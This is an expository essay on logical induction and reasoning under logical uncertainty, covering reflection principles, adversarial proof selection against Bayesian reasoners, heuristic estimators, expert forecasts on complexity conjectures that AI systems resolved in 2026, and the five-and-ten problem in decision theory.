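The inequality holds only up to an error that shrinks over time, so it guarantees little when the inductor assigns a very low probability to the later confidence. An error of 0.001 matters little if that probability is 20%, but it is far larger than a probability of one in a million.

The precise theorem also replaces the sharp cutoff at p with a gradual one, because a sharp cutoff would give the wrong answer for paradoxical sentences. Let φ state that its own price on some later day will be below 50 cents. Given that the price will be exactly 50 cents, φ is false, so its probability should be near zero. But given only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor gives φ a probability of about 50%. The inductor can therefore disagree with its later beliefs when they are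 bound to be wrong.

### Sirens and the reflection principle

Philosophers have debated a similar rule since Bas van Fraassen proposed his reflection principle, under which people should treat their future selves as experts. Roughly, your probability for A, supposing that you will later give it a probability of x, should be x. The usual counterexamples involve foreseeable lapses. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them, but that was no reason to think doing so was wise. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to such cases and generalized the principle, this time without relying on Dutch books.

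Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, instead restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will update by Bayes' theorem on true evidence. Briggs notes that the counterexamples matter beyond reflection, because philosophers also use Dutch books with bets at different times to argue for updating by Bayes' theorem. If these arguments support a faulty principle in one case, they may be unreliable in the other.

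A logical inductor doesn't meet Briggs's condition, because it doesn't update by Bayes' theorem, but it still satisfies a form of reflection. It does so because the same program produces its earlier and later beliefs, and traders exploit recurring lapses. The criterion allows absurd prices on a limited number of days, and so allows a single encounter with the Sirens, but it rules out an endless series of encounters at predictable times, because traders would learn to bet against the prices on those days.

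People don't have a comparable guarantee. A philosopher may trust the results of careful thought but not those of a drug or a charming speaker, and nobody has a specification of their own thinking that would separate the two in every case. People also know their own beliefs imperfectly. *Reflection and conditionalization* (van Fraassen 2023) discusses Michael Rescorla's work on how reflection relates to updating in that situation.

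### From "I will believe it" to "it is so"

The inductor has good reason to trust its later beliefs about a digit of pi, because its probabilities for sentences that the axioms settle converge to the truth if the axioms are true. Its probability for the consistency of Peano arithmetic needn't converge to the truth. The self-trust theorem still applies to that sentence, because a program can generate it every day, but the theorem only relates the inductor's present beliefs to its later ones.

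The two inductors from the previous section, whose probabilities for consistency settle at 90% and 2%, illustrate the difference. Each comes to expect that more thinking will leave its probability roughly unchanged. If the pessimistic inductor supposes that it will later be more than 97% sure that arithmetic is inconsistent, it gives inconsistency a probability of at least about 97%. Assuming that arithmetic is in fact consistent, the later conclusion it trusts is false.

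The two inductors don't have to agree even after they learn about each other. Each one's prices are the output of a computation, so the other can learn to predict them. But the question is never settled, so no trader can make unlimited profits from the disagreement, and neither inductor has to change its prices. Two philosophers could be in the same position, each rightly predicting that further reflection will confirm their own view. Someone who thinks the right answer is whatever ideal reflection would produce would then have to accept two right answers or say whose reflection counts.

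Self-trust means that someone can't reasonably keep saying "I think this view is probably false, but I expect to be convinced of it next year, and my reasoning will be sound". They should either move towards the view now or say what they expect to distort their reasoning.

### Misleading a mathematician with true theorems

A selection of valid arguments might still mislead a reasoner. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Abram Demski proves that someone who chooses which proofs to present can push the beliefs of certain Bayesian reasoners up and down forever without telling them anything false.

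The simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, concerns a reasoner whose probabilities are computable and respect "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner gives every theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability above zero, and updates by Bayes' rule on each theorem it sees. An adversary who chooses which theorems the reasoner sees can push the probability of any sentence it is unsure about as low or as high as they like.

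To lower it, the adversary looks for a theorem t that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely given x. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 50% given x, and every sentence the axioms refute would have one below 50%. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by comparing each probability with 50%, but logicians have proved that no program can do this.

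The adversary then shows the reasoner a proof of "if x, then t". This is a theorem because t is one. It removes the cases in which x is true and t is false, which made up at least half of the probability of x, but it leaves all the cases in which x is false. The odds of x are therefore at most half of what they were:

P(x and t) / P(not x) ≤ ½ × P(x) / P(not x).

If the reasoner started at 50%, its probability is now at most 33%. The updated probabilities still meet all the assumptions, so the adversary can find another theorem and repeat the process. After ten rounds, the odds are at most 1 to 1,024, and the probability is below 0.1%. To raise the probability of x, the adversary lowers the probability of "not x" in the same way.

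Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this incredible may reasonably become less sure of the axiom. The adversary uses many such surprising consequences, all of which shift belief in the same direction.

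If the axioms neither prove nor disprove x, the adversary can keep moving the reasoner's probability for x up and down forever. Demski shows how to insert extra theorems into any list of proofs so that the probabilities of some sentences repeatedly swing ever closer to 0% and then to 100%. If the axioms do prove or disprove x, the reasoner may still be nearly certain of the wrong answer until the proof arrives.

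Demski mainly worries that mathematicians might do this to themselves by following up one side of a question before the other. Philosophers could do the same. A student who reads fifty arguments that draw strange consequences from a moral principle, and none that do so for its rivals, may end up with a low opinion of the principle even though every argument was valid.

One commenter on Demski's post suggested always following "if x, then t" with "if not x, then t". Together, the two statements establish only that t is true. Learning t restores the original odds of x only if the reasoner considered t equally likely whether or not x was true, so the suggestion would fail for some choices of t.

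Another suggestion was for the reasoner to consider who is choosing the proofs. Someone who sees only red balls from a pit of colored balls should draw different conclusions depending on whether a person picked them out or they came up at random. But Demski's follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, sketched a result that blocks some solutions of this kind. An adversary too weak to find proofs that halve the odds can get the same effect with proofs that shift the odds less.

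Demski also proved a version for a reasoner that updates on "t has a proof" rather than on t. That reasoner uses a logic called GLS, in which anything provable is true. The aim was for the reasoner to respond to each proof as it would have endorsed beforehand. Demski soon called this a highly questionable model of limited reasoning in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, partly because of the trolling result.

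### A Bayesian who resists

Sam Eisenstat later found a Bayesian reasoner whose beliefs an adversary can't manipulate in this way. Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* and drew it as a comic in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018).

Eisenstat's reasoner assumes that nature draws sentences at random and announces them as true. Each draw has a fixed positive probability μ(S) of producing the sentence S. If a sentence contradicts earlier announcements by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", nature skips it and draws again. The reasoner's probability for S is the chance that nature will ever announce S. When the reasoner sees a proof of a sentence, it updates on nature having announced that sentence *next*, not just on the sentence being true.

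That change defeats the trick. Suppose the adversary presents "if x, then t". In Eisenstat's model, this draw depended only on the announcements before it, so it isn't evidence about later draws. It only means that nature can no longer announce both x and "not t". The next draw is still x with probability at least μ(x), so until the announcements settle x, its probability stays between μ(x) and 1 - μ(not x), whatever the adversary does.

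The probabilities also converge. For any sentence x, there is a large but finite set of sentences through which future draws will almost certainly settle x. That set has only finitely many truth assignments, so the reasoner eventually sees every relation among its sentences that it will ever see. After that, a new theorem about other sentences barely changes the probability of x. The final probabilities depend on which sentences nature announces, but not on their order. If these include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the final probabilities are coherent.

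The limits on each probability can be very wide. If μ(x) is 0.1% and μ(not x) is 0.05%, the adversary may be able to move the probability of x anywhere from 0.1% to 99.95% for a while. A commenter on the illustrated version pointed out that almost every sentence can swing across nearly the whole range before it settles. The values of μ can't add up to more than 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a value above 1%.

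The reasoner also never learns how its source behaves. After a thousand theorems chosen to discredit x, it still expects the next one to be a random draw from μ. This assumption protects the reasoner from an adversary, but it is false when an adversary is choosing the theorems, and it keeps the reasoner from noticing patterns in what it sees. In the illustrated version, Demski still calls logical induction "the gold standard for logical uncertainty".

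### What an adversary can do to a logical inductor

A deductive process can list sentences in any computable order, and Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm produces a logical inductor for each one. An adversary that is a computer program can even choose the order based on the inductor's earlier prices, because the adversary and the inductor together are still computable. The prices provably converge for every such order.

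The trolling theorem doesn't apply because a logical inductor doesn't update by Bayes' theorem on each new proof. When "if x, then t" appears, the price of x doesn't have to move to its old conditional probability. If the price fell after earlier proofs of this kind and then recovered, traders can profit by buying during the next fall, which makes the fall smaller.

The criterion still doesn't limit how many times an adversary can make a price swing before it settles. An adversary can also withhold an important theorem for as long as they like. If they never list it, and the theorems they do list don't imply it, the inductor treats it as an independent sentence and never becomes certain of it.

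The order of proofs could also affect the final probability of an independent sentence, which can be neither proved nor disproved. The order doesn't affect this probability for Eisenstat's reasoner, but the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee the same for every logical inductor. Even for a single order, the criterion allows one inductor to settle at 90% and another at 2%. A logical inductor's probability for an independent sentence will eventually settle, but someone who chose the proofs may have influenced the value it settles on.

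### Changing one's mind without new evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued for a more flexible account of belief change, which he called radical probabilism, decades before logical induction. On the standard Bayesian account, a person learns some proposition for certain and adjusts everything else to it. Jeffrey pointed out that experience often doesn't supply such a proposition. Someone who glances at a cloth in dim light may become 80% sure that it is red without being able to name anything they learned for certain. For a shift that moves the probability of A to c, Jeffrey proposed the rule

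P_new(B) = c × P(B | A) + (1 - c) × P(B | not A).

If a red cloth has a 50% chance of being Anna's scarf, any other cloth has a 5% chance, and the probability c that this cloth is red is 0.8, then the probability that it is her scarf becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 41%. When c is 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian rule.

Jeffrey also allowed updates that change the conditional probabilities themselves. The Dutch book argument against such updates assumes that the bookie knows in advance how the person will update. People often don't know this about themselves, particularly when the change will come from thinking. A mathematician has to do a long calculation to find out how it will affect their view of a conjecture. Demski therefore regards logical induction as a detailed version of Jeffrey's view. In logical induction, thinking for longer is a legitimate reason to change a belief, even if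 it doesn't produce a proof.

Bayesian updating can fail to settle even without an adversary. Suppose a reasoner thinks a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time and considers these equally likely, but the coin is fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the reasoner gives each hypothesis 50%, and the next toss raises one of them to 67%. With a fair coin this happens infinitely often, so the reasoner never settles. Including a fair coin among the hypotheses would solve this case, but in mathematics and philosophy nobody can list every hypothesis in advance.

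Jeffrey's flexibility doesn't solve the problem by itself. His view permits everything that Bayesian updating permits, and more, so it can't guarantee convergence where Bayesian updating doesn't. Logical induction guarantees convergence because it sets a stricter test, which a reasoner can fail even if the trader betting against it isn't sure to win any single bet.

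## Single conjectures: what the theory says and how experts have fared

Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper by discussing uncertainty about single conjectures. Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. The twin prime conjecture makes the same claim for a distance of two, so Zhang's result tempted them to become more confident in it, and they asked by how much they should. Most philosophical questions also come one at a time. Someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat fish wants an opinion on that question soon, and a guarantee about infinite sequences of questions may not help.

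### What one ruined day costs

A market can meet the criterion despite absurd prices on finitely many days, by a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call closure under finite perturbations. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, they take a logical inductor and set the price of every sentence to $1 on day 23. The market still meets the criterion, even though a sentence and its negation both cost $1 that day.

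To see why, suppose a trader exploited the ruined market. This trader could be rewritten to place no orders until day 24 and to use $1 wherever a later order refers to a price on day 23. From day 24 onwards, it would place the same orders in the original market as it did in the ruined one, at the same prices. The skipped orders involved finitely many shares, so skipping them changes its net worth by a limited amount. The rewritten trader would therefore exploit the original market, which no trader can do.

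The theorem is partly reassuring, because a logical inductor recovers from a day of bad probabilities, whereas a Bayesian who gives a claim a probability of zero can never raise it by conditioning. But the same argument applies if someone corrupts the inductor's probabilities for any finite number of days, even a billion years' worth.

### No timetable for good prices

The known bounds on how long one has to wait are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm adds one new trader a day, and the prices become slower to compute as traders accumulate. Adding a trader only every thousand days would make the prices faster to compute. The market would still be a logical inductor, because every trader joins eventually, but each mistake would last until the trader that corrects it joined.

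A better algorithm could settle particular sentences sooner, but no program could predict how long its prices will take to settle for every sentence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and name a day from which its price stays within 20 cents of its limit. On that day, every theorem would cost at least 80 cents and every refutable sentence at most 20, since their limits are $1 and $0. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by checking their prices, which is known to be impossible.

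For any finite list of sentences, any deadline, and any choice of fractions between 0 and 1, some logical inductor gives those sentences exactly those probabilities every day until the deadline. After that, the probabilities converge as usual, but no general method can calculate when they will be close to their limits. The criterion therefore does not rule out any opinion that someone might hold about the twin prime conjecture today, and no one could tell from a finite record of a person's opinions whether they reason as a logical inductor would.

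Running the algorithm would give a definite price for a conjecture, but an early price depends heavily on the order in which the programmer happened to list the traders. Two programmers with different lists could get 5% and 95% for the same conjecture, and neither would have made a mistake by the theory's standards.

### Estimating one claim from its parts

Mathematicians form opinions about single conjectures, often by a rough calculation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to turn this practice into a theory in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They presume that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary, and they credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same principle in 2012.

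Twin primes are an example. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If n being prime were independent of n + 2 being prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)² for n near x. Adding up these probabilities for all numbers below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

But there is an argument against treating n and n + 2 as independent. Two independent numbers would both be odd a quarter of the time, whereas n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 lowers it by a quarter, because two independent numbers would both be non-multiples of 3 in 4/9 of cases, but n and n + 2 are in only 1/3. Making the same correction for every prime multiplies the original estimate by about 1.32, which gives 8,250 pairs. The true count is 8,169. The estimate grows without limit as the range grows, which is a reason to believe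 the conjecture without relying on the track record of any other conjecture.

The method can also fail badly, as it does on the question of whether two positive cubes can sum to a cube. If such sums are as likely to be cubes as other numbers of their size, the expected number of solutions grows without limit, though very slowly. But there are none, as Leonhard Euler argued in the eighteenth century using the structure of the equation, which the rough calculation ignores.

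A good method therefore has to revise its estimate when someone points out such structure. Christiano and colleagues call such a procedure a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments and returns an estimate of the expression's value. They propose coherence conditions for it and suggest testing ideas on Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Similarly, a logical inductor's current price for a sentence matches its expected future price.

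A related idea concerns claims that look nearly impossible according to such calculations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why people believe, without proof, that all ten digits are equally common in pi, and answered that there is no apparent reason for them not to be. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did their work, studies how to explain the behavior of neural networks. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a conjecture about circuits.

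The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits without ever sending two inputs to the same output. For n = 10, about a million of the possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10^445. The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has this property, there is a reasonably short explanation that a fast program can check. The explanation need not be a full proof, but the program must reject every purported explanation for 99% of random circuits. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

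Milder coincidences need no explanation. In a comment on the center's post, Jacob Hilton considers possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and ought to occur 1% of the time each. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should occur by luck. Likewise, a philosopher impressed by an agreement between two theories might ask how many other agreements would have seemed equally impressive.

These methods give a probability for a single claim today, which the logical induction criterion doesn't, but there is no guarantee yet that the probability is a good one. People who estimate the chances that open conjectures are true also have no such guarantee, and in 2026 many of them found out whether they had been right.

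### What theorists believed about hard problems

Complexity theorists, who study how many steps computations require, have recorded their beliefs unusually often. Their central question is whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Here "quickly" means in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group.

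Bill Gasarch has polled researchers three times on whether P = NP. Hemaspaandra and Gasarch report in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* that 61% of respondents answered that P ≠ NP in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among those known to have thought seriously about the problem, the figure in 2019 was 99%.

These percentages are shares of respondents and don't measure how confident anyone is. If every respondent were 60% sure that P ≠ NP, the poll would report 100%. Individual probabilities are rarer, but Ryan Williams, a leading theorist, published a list of his in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*. Lipton (2019) noted in *predicting when pnp is resolved* that Williams put only 80% on P ≠ NP and gave even odds that NC¹ and TC⁰, two much smaller classes of problems, are equal.

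Fortnow objected in *NP is Hard* (2018) that a 20% chance of P = NP was "nearly 20% too high". Williams and others had pointed to past surprises in the field as a reason for doubt. Fortnow replied that they were picking out a few results and ignoring the vast majority of theorems, which had turned out as expected. He added that there had been no comparable surprises since the early 1990s.

### The answers of 2026

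The surprises resumed in October 2026. Over two months, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic settled many questions on which theorists had firm opinions.

| Question | What experts expected | Answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes | Yes |
| Is VP different from VNP? | Yes | Yes |
| Can computers with very little memory do without randomness (L = BPL)? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the unique games conjecture true? | Divided | Yes |
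| Does 3-SAT take exponential time? | Often assumed, with some open doubts | No |
| Is the exponent of matrix multiplication 2? | Many were confident that it is | No, it is 9/4 |
| Does 3SUM take about n² steps? | Yes | No |
| Do all-pairs shortest paths take about n³ steps? | Yes | No |
| Does integer multiplication take about n log n steps? | Yes | No |
| Does every quantum operation become efficient with a suitable lookup table? | Most expected not | Yes |

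VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. They differ only in that the determinant gives half its terms a minus sign. A polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant, and the new proof establishes that it isn't enough to compute the permanent.

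The Riemann hypothesis has unusually strong heuristic support. Each whole number can be given a value of +1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, -1 if it is a product of an odd number of them, and 0 if any prime divides it more than once. The hypothesis is equivalent to the sum of these values up to x growing hardly any faster than the square root of x, as it would if coin tosses had decided the signs. Among the first million numbers, 607,926 have a value of +1 or -1. Coin tosses would typically give a total about 780 away from zero, and the actual total is 212.

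The comparison with coin tosses also suggests that the total should sometimes exceed the square root of x. It didn't in any case that anyone had checked, and some mathematicians conjectured that it never would. In 1985, Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that it sometimes does, so the rough coin-toss calculation was a better guide than the many checked cases that fit the conjecture.

The belief about 3SUM had a weaker basis. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier. He thought that no method could take substantially fewer than n² steps, mainly because many people had looked for a faster method, which he said "is not mathematical evidence". He had a better reason to believe P ≠ NP, since a fast method for one well-known problem would give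 fast methods for everything in NP. For 3SUM, he knew of only 15 to 20 problems that would become easier together, and he wished for something stronger.

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) then solved 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps. They also solved all-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, in about n^2.9995 steps instead of n³. The improvements are tiny, but both hypotheses ruled out any such improvement, however small.

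Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, recounts that mathematicians thought for millennia that the method taught in schools was the fastest, until a 23-year-old found a better one in 1960. Later methods reduced the number of steps for two n-digit numbers to about n log n, and many experts expected no further improvement. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's method replaces log n with log n raised to a power just below 1. Aaronson adds that L = BPL was never in serious doubt, that many theorists had doubted the unique games conjecture, and that most had expected the opposite of the result on quantum operations.

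Matrix multiplication is the clearest case of overconfidence. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω operations, and the question was the value of ω. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" that ω = 2. He was skeptical because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had no strong argument for a larger value either.

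Gasarch used a different sort of evidence: how "pretty" a number is. In *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), he discusses whether pretty numbers are more likely to be final answers. The best upper bound had fallen from 2.376 in 1990 to 2.371177 in August 2026, and in October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. Gasarch considered 2.371177 too ugly to be the true value, but thought 2.25 might be. He was right about both. Pretty numbers can still be improved, though. For a version of the traveling salesman problem, the best known method guaranteed a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some people took 1.5 to be the limit until 2020, when three researchers improved it by about one part in 10^36.

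OpenAI proved in November that 2.25 is right. Gasarch admits in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had expected either a further improvement or a period without one, after which he would have started to believe in 2.25. A proof that no improvement is possible "never occurred to" him. A logical inductor would at least have assigned a probability to the sentence that such a proof exists. People often leave out possibilities, and adjusting the probabilities they do state cannot correct this.

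### How little the record shows about calibration

Eight of the ten questions in the table had a clear expected answer, and five of those answers were wrong. If the questions were independent and chosen at random, this would be strong evidence of overconfidence, because an expert who was 90% sure of each expected answer would get five or more wrong only about once in 2,300 tries.

But they are not a random sample. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's October release contained solutions to 372 problems, fewer than 10% of those the company had given its system. Aaronson and Gasarch then picked the results that interested them, which favors surprising ones. Fame also distorts the sample. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it.

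Some answers are also much easier to prove than others. Refuting the claim that 3SUM takes n² steps requires only one faster algorithm, but proving it requires ruling out all such algorithms. Suppose experts are 90% confident in each of 1,000 claims like this, and 900 of them are true. If researchers prove 5% of the true claims and refute half of the false ones, they will confirm 45 and refute 50. The experts will appear to be wrong more than half the time, even though they are perfectly calibrated.

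Gasarch's 2019 poll tested this effect by asking people who believed that P ≠ NP to imagine three eminent theorists telling them that someone had settled the question, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 80% would still have bet on P ≠ NP. Gasarch would have switched, because a proof that P = NP could consist of one clever algorithm and turn up at any time, whereas a proof of P ≠ NP seemed very far away. News that a question has been settled can therefore be evidence about the answer.

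The questions aren't independent either. Both of Alman and Vassilevska Williams's results follow from a single algorithm, which also refutes several other hypotheses. Counting each of these as a separate error would be like separately counting every sentence in one of the "clusters" that depend on the same digit of pi. Even with a random, independent sample, it would take roughly a hundred questions to tell an expert who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time.

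Finally, few people wrote down a probability in advance. "Extreme confidence" could mean 90% or 99.9%, and Aaronson described his doubts about ω = 2 after learning that they were justified. Gasarch's forecasts for the unique games conjecture had dates but were still awkward to score. According to his *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he predicted in 2006 that someone would prove it by 2011, which was wrong, and in 2016 that someone would prove it by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he predicted a proof by 2046. He counts that forecast as literally right but really wrong, because he had been thinking of ten to twenty years and the proof came within months.

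### Checking one expert's numbers

A different test is to check for coherence, which requires only a few probabilities from one person. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson writes that he had been 97% sure that P ≠ NP. He lowered this to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

The exponential time hypothesis says that solving 3-SAT, a standard problem in NP about satisfying many simple logical conditions at once, takes a number of steps exponential in the number of variables. If P = NP, the hypothesis is false, because 3-SAT then has a fast solution. Learning that it is false should therefore make P = NP more likely. Let q be the probability someone gave to the hypothesis being false on the supposition that P ≠ NP. If they started with a 3% chance that P = NP, Bayes' theorem gives a new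 chance of

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97q).

This equals 5% if q is about 59%. Aaronson's small change therefore fits someone who already thought the hypothesis more likely false than true. Someone who was 90% sure the hypothesis was true, assuming P ≠ NP, would have to raise the probability of P = NP from 3% to 24%.

Such a person could defend a smaller change by pointing to the refutation's details. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, which is still nearly exponential. It applies to 3-SAT and similar problems but gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. If P = NP, one might have expected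 the hypothesis to fail by a wider margin. An algorithm this slow is therefore weaker evidence for P = NP than the hypothesis being false would be on its own.

Neither Bayes' theorem nor the logical induction criterion determines the size of that correction. Aaronson's increase from 95% to 96% raises the same question as Zhang's theorem did for twin primes. It raises the odds of P ≠ NP from 19 to 1 up to 24 to 1, so he treated the proofs of VP ≠ VNP as about 1.26 times as likely if P ≠ NP as if P = NP. Fortnow is more cautious about how much they help. He points out that VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply the corresponding statement about ordinary computation, because circuits that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary ones.

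The two also disagreed about how close P versus NP is to being settled. On November 24, Fortnow wrote that settling it was still "far out of reach for man or machine". A day later, after the matrix multiplication result, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

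## Actions never taken: the missing test of a counterfactual

The answers of 2026 arrived regardless of what theorists had believed beforehand. But we may never learn how a rejected option, such as a job someone turns down, would have turned out. Suppose someone has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and mistakenly thinks the $10 bill is worthless. They take the $5, learn nothing about the $10 bill, and choose the same way next time.

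A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between $5 and $10. People have no trouble with this choice in practice, but a program that can reason about its own code may take the $5 without making an error in its reasoning.

### A proof that makes itself true

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. Traditional models put the agent outside its environment and give each action a known result. But if an agent's code is part of the world, the code determines which action it takes, and every other action is logically impossible.

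A program can choose between $5 and $10 by looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if the program takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y". If it finds such a proof with x larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the sentence in which x is $5 and y is zero. If the program finds a proof of S, it takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true.

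A proof of S would therefore make S true, and Peano arithmetic can prove this. Löb's theorem states that whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. A program that searches for long enough will find a proof of S and take the $5, without having proved anything false. Levine describes a case where the same theorem leads to a better outcome. Two programs that each cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate both end up cooperating.

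Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible condition a counterpossible. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) gives two examples about Thomas Hobbes, who wrongly thought he had constructed a square with the same area as a given circle, using only ruler and compass. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, while "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. On Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's standard account of counterfactuals, both are true simply because the construction is impossible.

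Timothy Williamson defends this verdict because it keeps the logic strong. His opponents, who hold that some counterpossibles are false, reply that it makes proofs by contradiction senseless, since in these proofs mathematicians work out what would follow from something impossible. An agent choosing between bills needs something like the opponents' view, because the standard account makes both "I would get $10" and "I would get nothing" true of the bill it doesn't take. The agent also needs a way to find out which of the two is false.

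### Why conditional probabilities don't help

A logical inductor seems to offer a way to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, because the agent can estimate its reward conditional on taking each one. As Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that this approach fails. His agent compares the two conditional expectations each day and takes the $5 if the expected reward for doing so is higher. For some logical inductors, the agent takes the $5 forever instead of learning to take the $10.

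The failure comes from how conditional bets work. To bet that the agent gets $10 if it takes the $10 bill, a trader buys one share of "the agent takes the $10 bill and gets $10" and funds the purchase by selling q shares of "the agent takes the $10 bill", where q is the current conditional probability. If the agent takes the $5, all these shares are worthless and the bet is void.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 bill and almost nothing if it takes the $10 bill. The agent therefore takes the $5. The trader's first bet is accurate and its second is void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Traders who correctly predict the payoff of the $10 bill have too little money to move the price, and they never get richer because their bets on that bill are void too.

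This doesn't violate any of the theorems about logical relations between sentences. Suppose "the agent takes the $10 bill" costs 0.1 cents and "the agent takes the $10 bill and gets $10" costs 0.001 cents. The axioms imply that these sentences are both true or both false, so their prices should be equal, and they are, to within a tenth of a cent. But the probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the bill is the ratio of the prices, which is 1% when it should be 100%. As the probability of taking the $10 bill falls to zero, an error in the prices can also shrink to zero and still make the ratio badly wrong. Conditioning on new axioms doesn't have this problem, because the probability of a consistent list of axioms stays above zero.

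Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee for counterpossible questions, and they explain why this matters for decisions. A deterministic program that compares three actions must consider what would follow if it produced each of the three outputs, although only one is possible.

Proofs can solve the problem in this example. The rules imply that the $10 bill pays $10, so the agent will value it correctly if its inductor gives probability 1 to everything already proved, keeps its probabilities consistent, and gives the action nonzero probability. Proofs don't help when the result of an action is too hard to prove in advance, which is when an agent would most want an inductor.

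### What forced exploration adds and costs

The usual remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action to which the inductor assigns a probability below, say, 1%. If the probability of taking the $10 falls below that threshold, the agent takes it. The wealthy trader's bets are then settled, and the trader loses its money. The agent ends up taking the $10 at least 99% of the time.

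With two bills, the remaining 1% costs at most 5 cents per decision on average. But if an agent controls a power station, occasionally taking an action only because it seemed unlikely could be disastrous.

Exploration can also mislead the agent, because taking an action as an experiment can have different results from taking it routinely. Garrabrant's example resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people whom it expects to leave some money behind. The agent takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and also receives $100 times the inductor's probability that it will take the $5. An agent that reliably takes the $5 gets nearly $105, and one that reliably takes the $10 gets little more than $10. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so on those days the bonus doesn't depend on which bill the agent takes, and taking the $10 earns $5 more. The agent therefore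 learns to take the $10 and loses almost all of the bonus.

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns what an agent would have done if it had learned something different. In his example, the agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, while a powerful predictor considers both equally likely. The agent keeps the bill it takes. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would take the $5 if the bit were 0.

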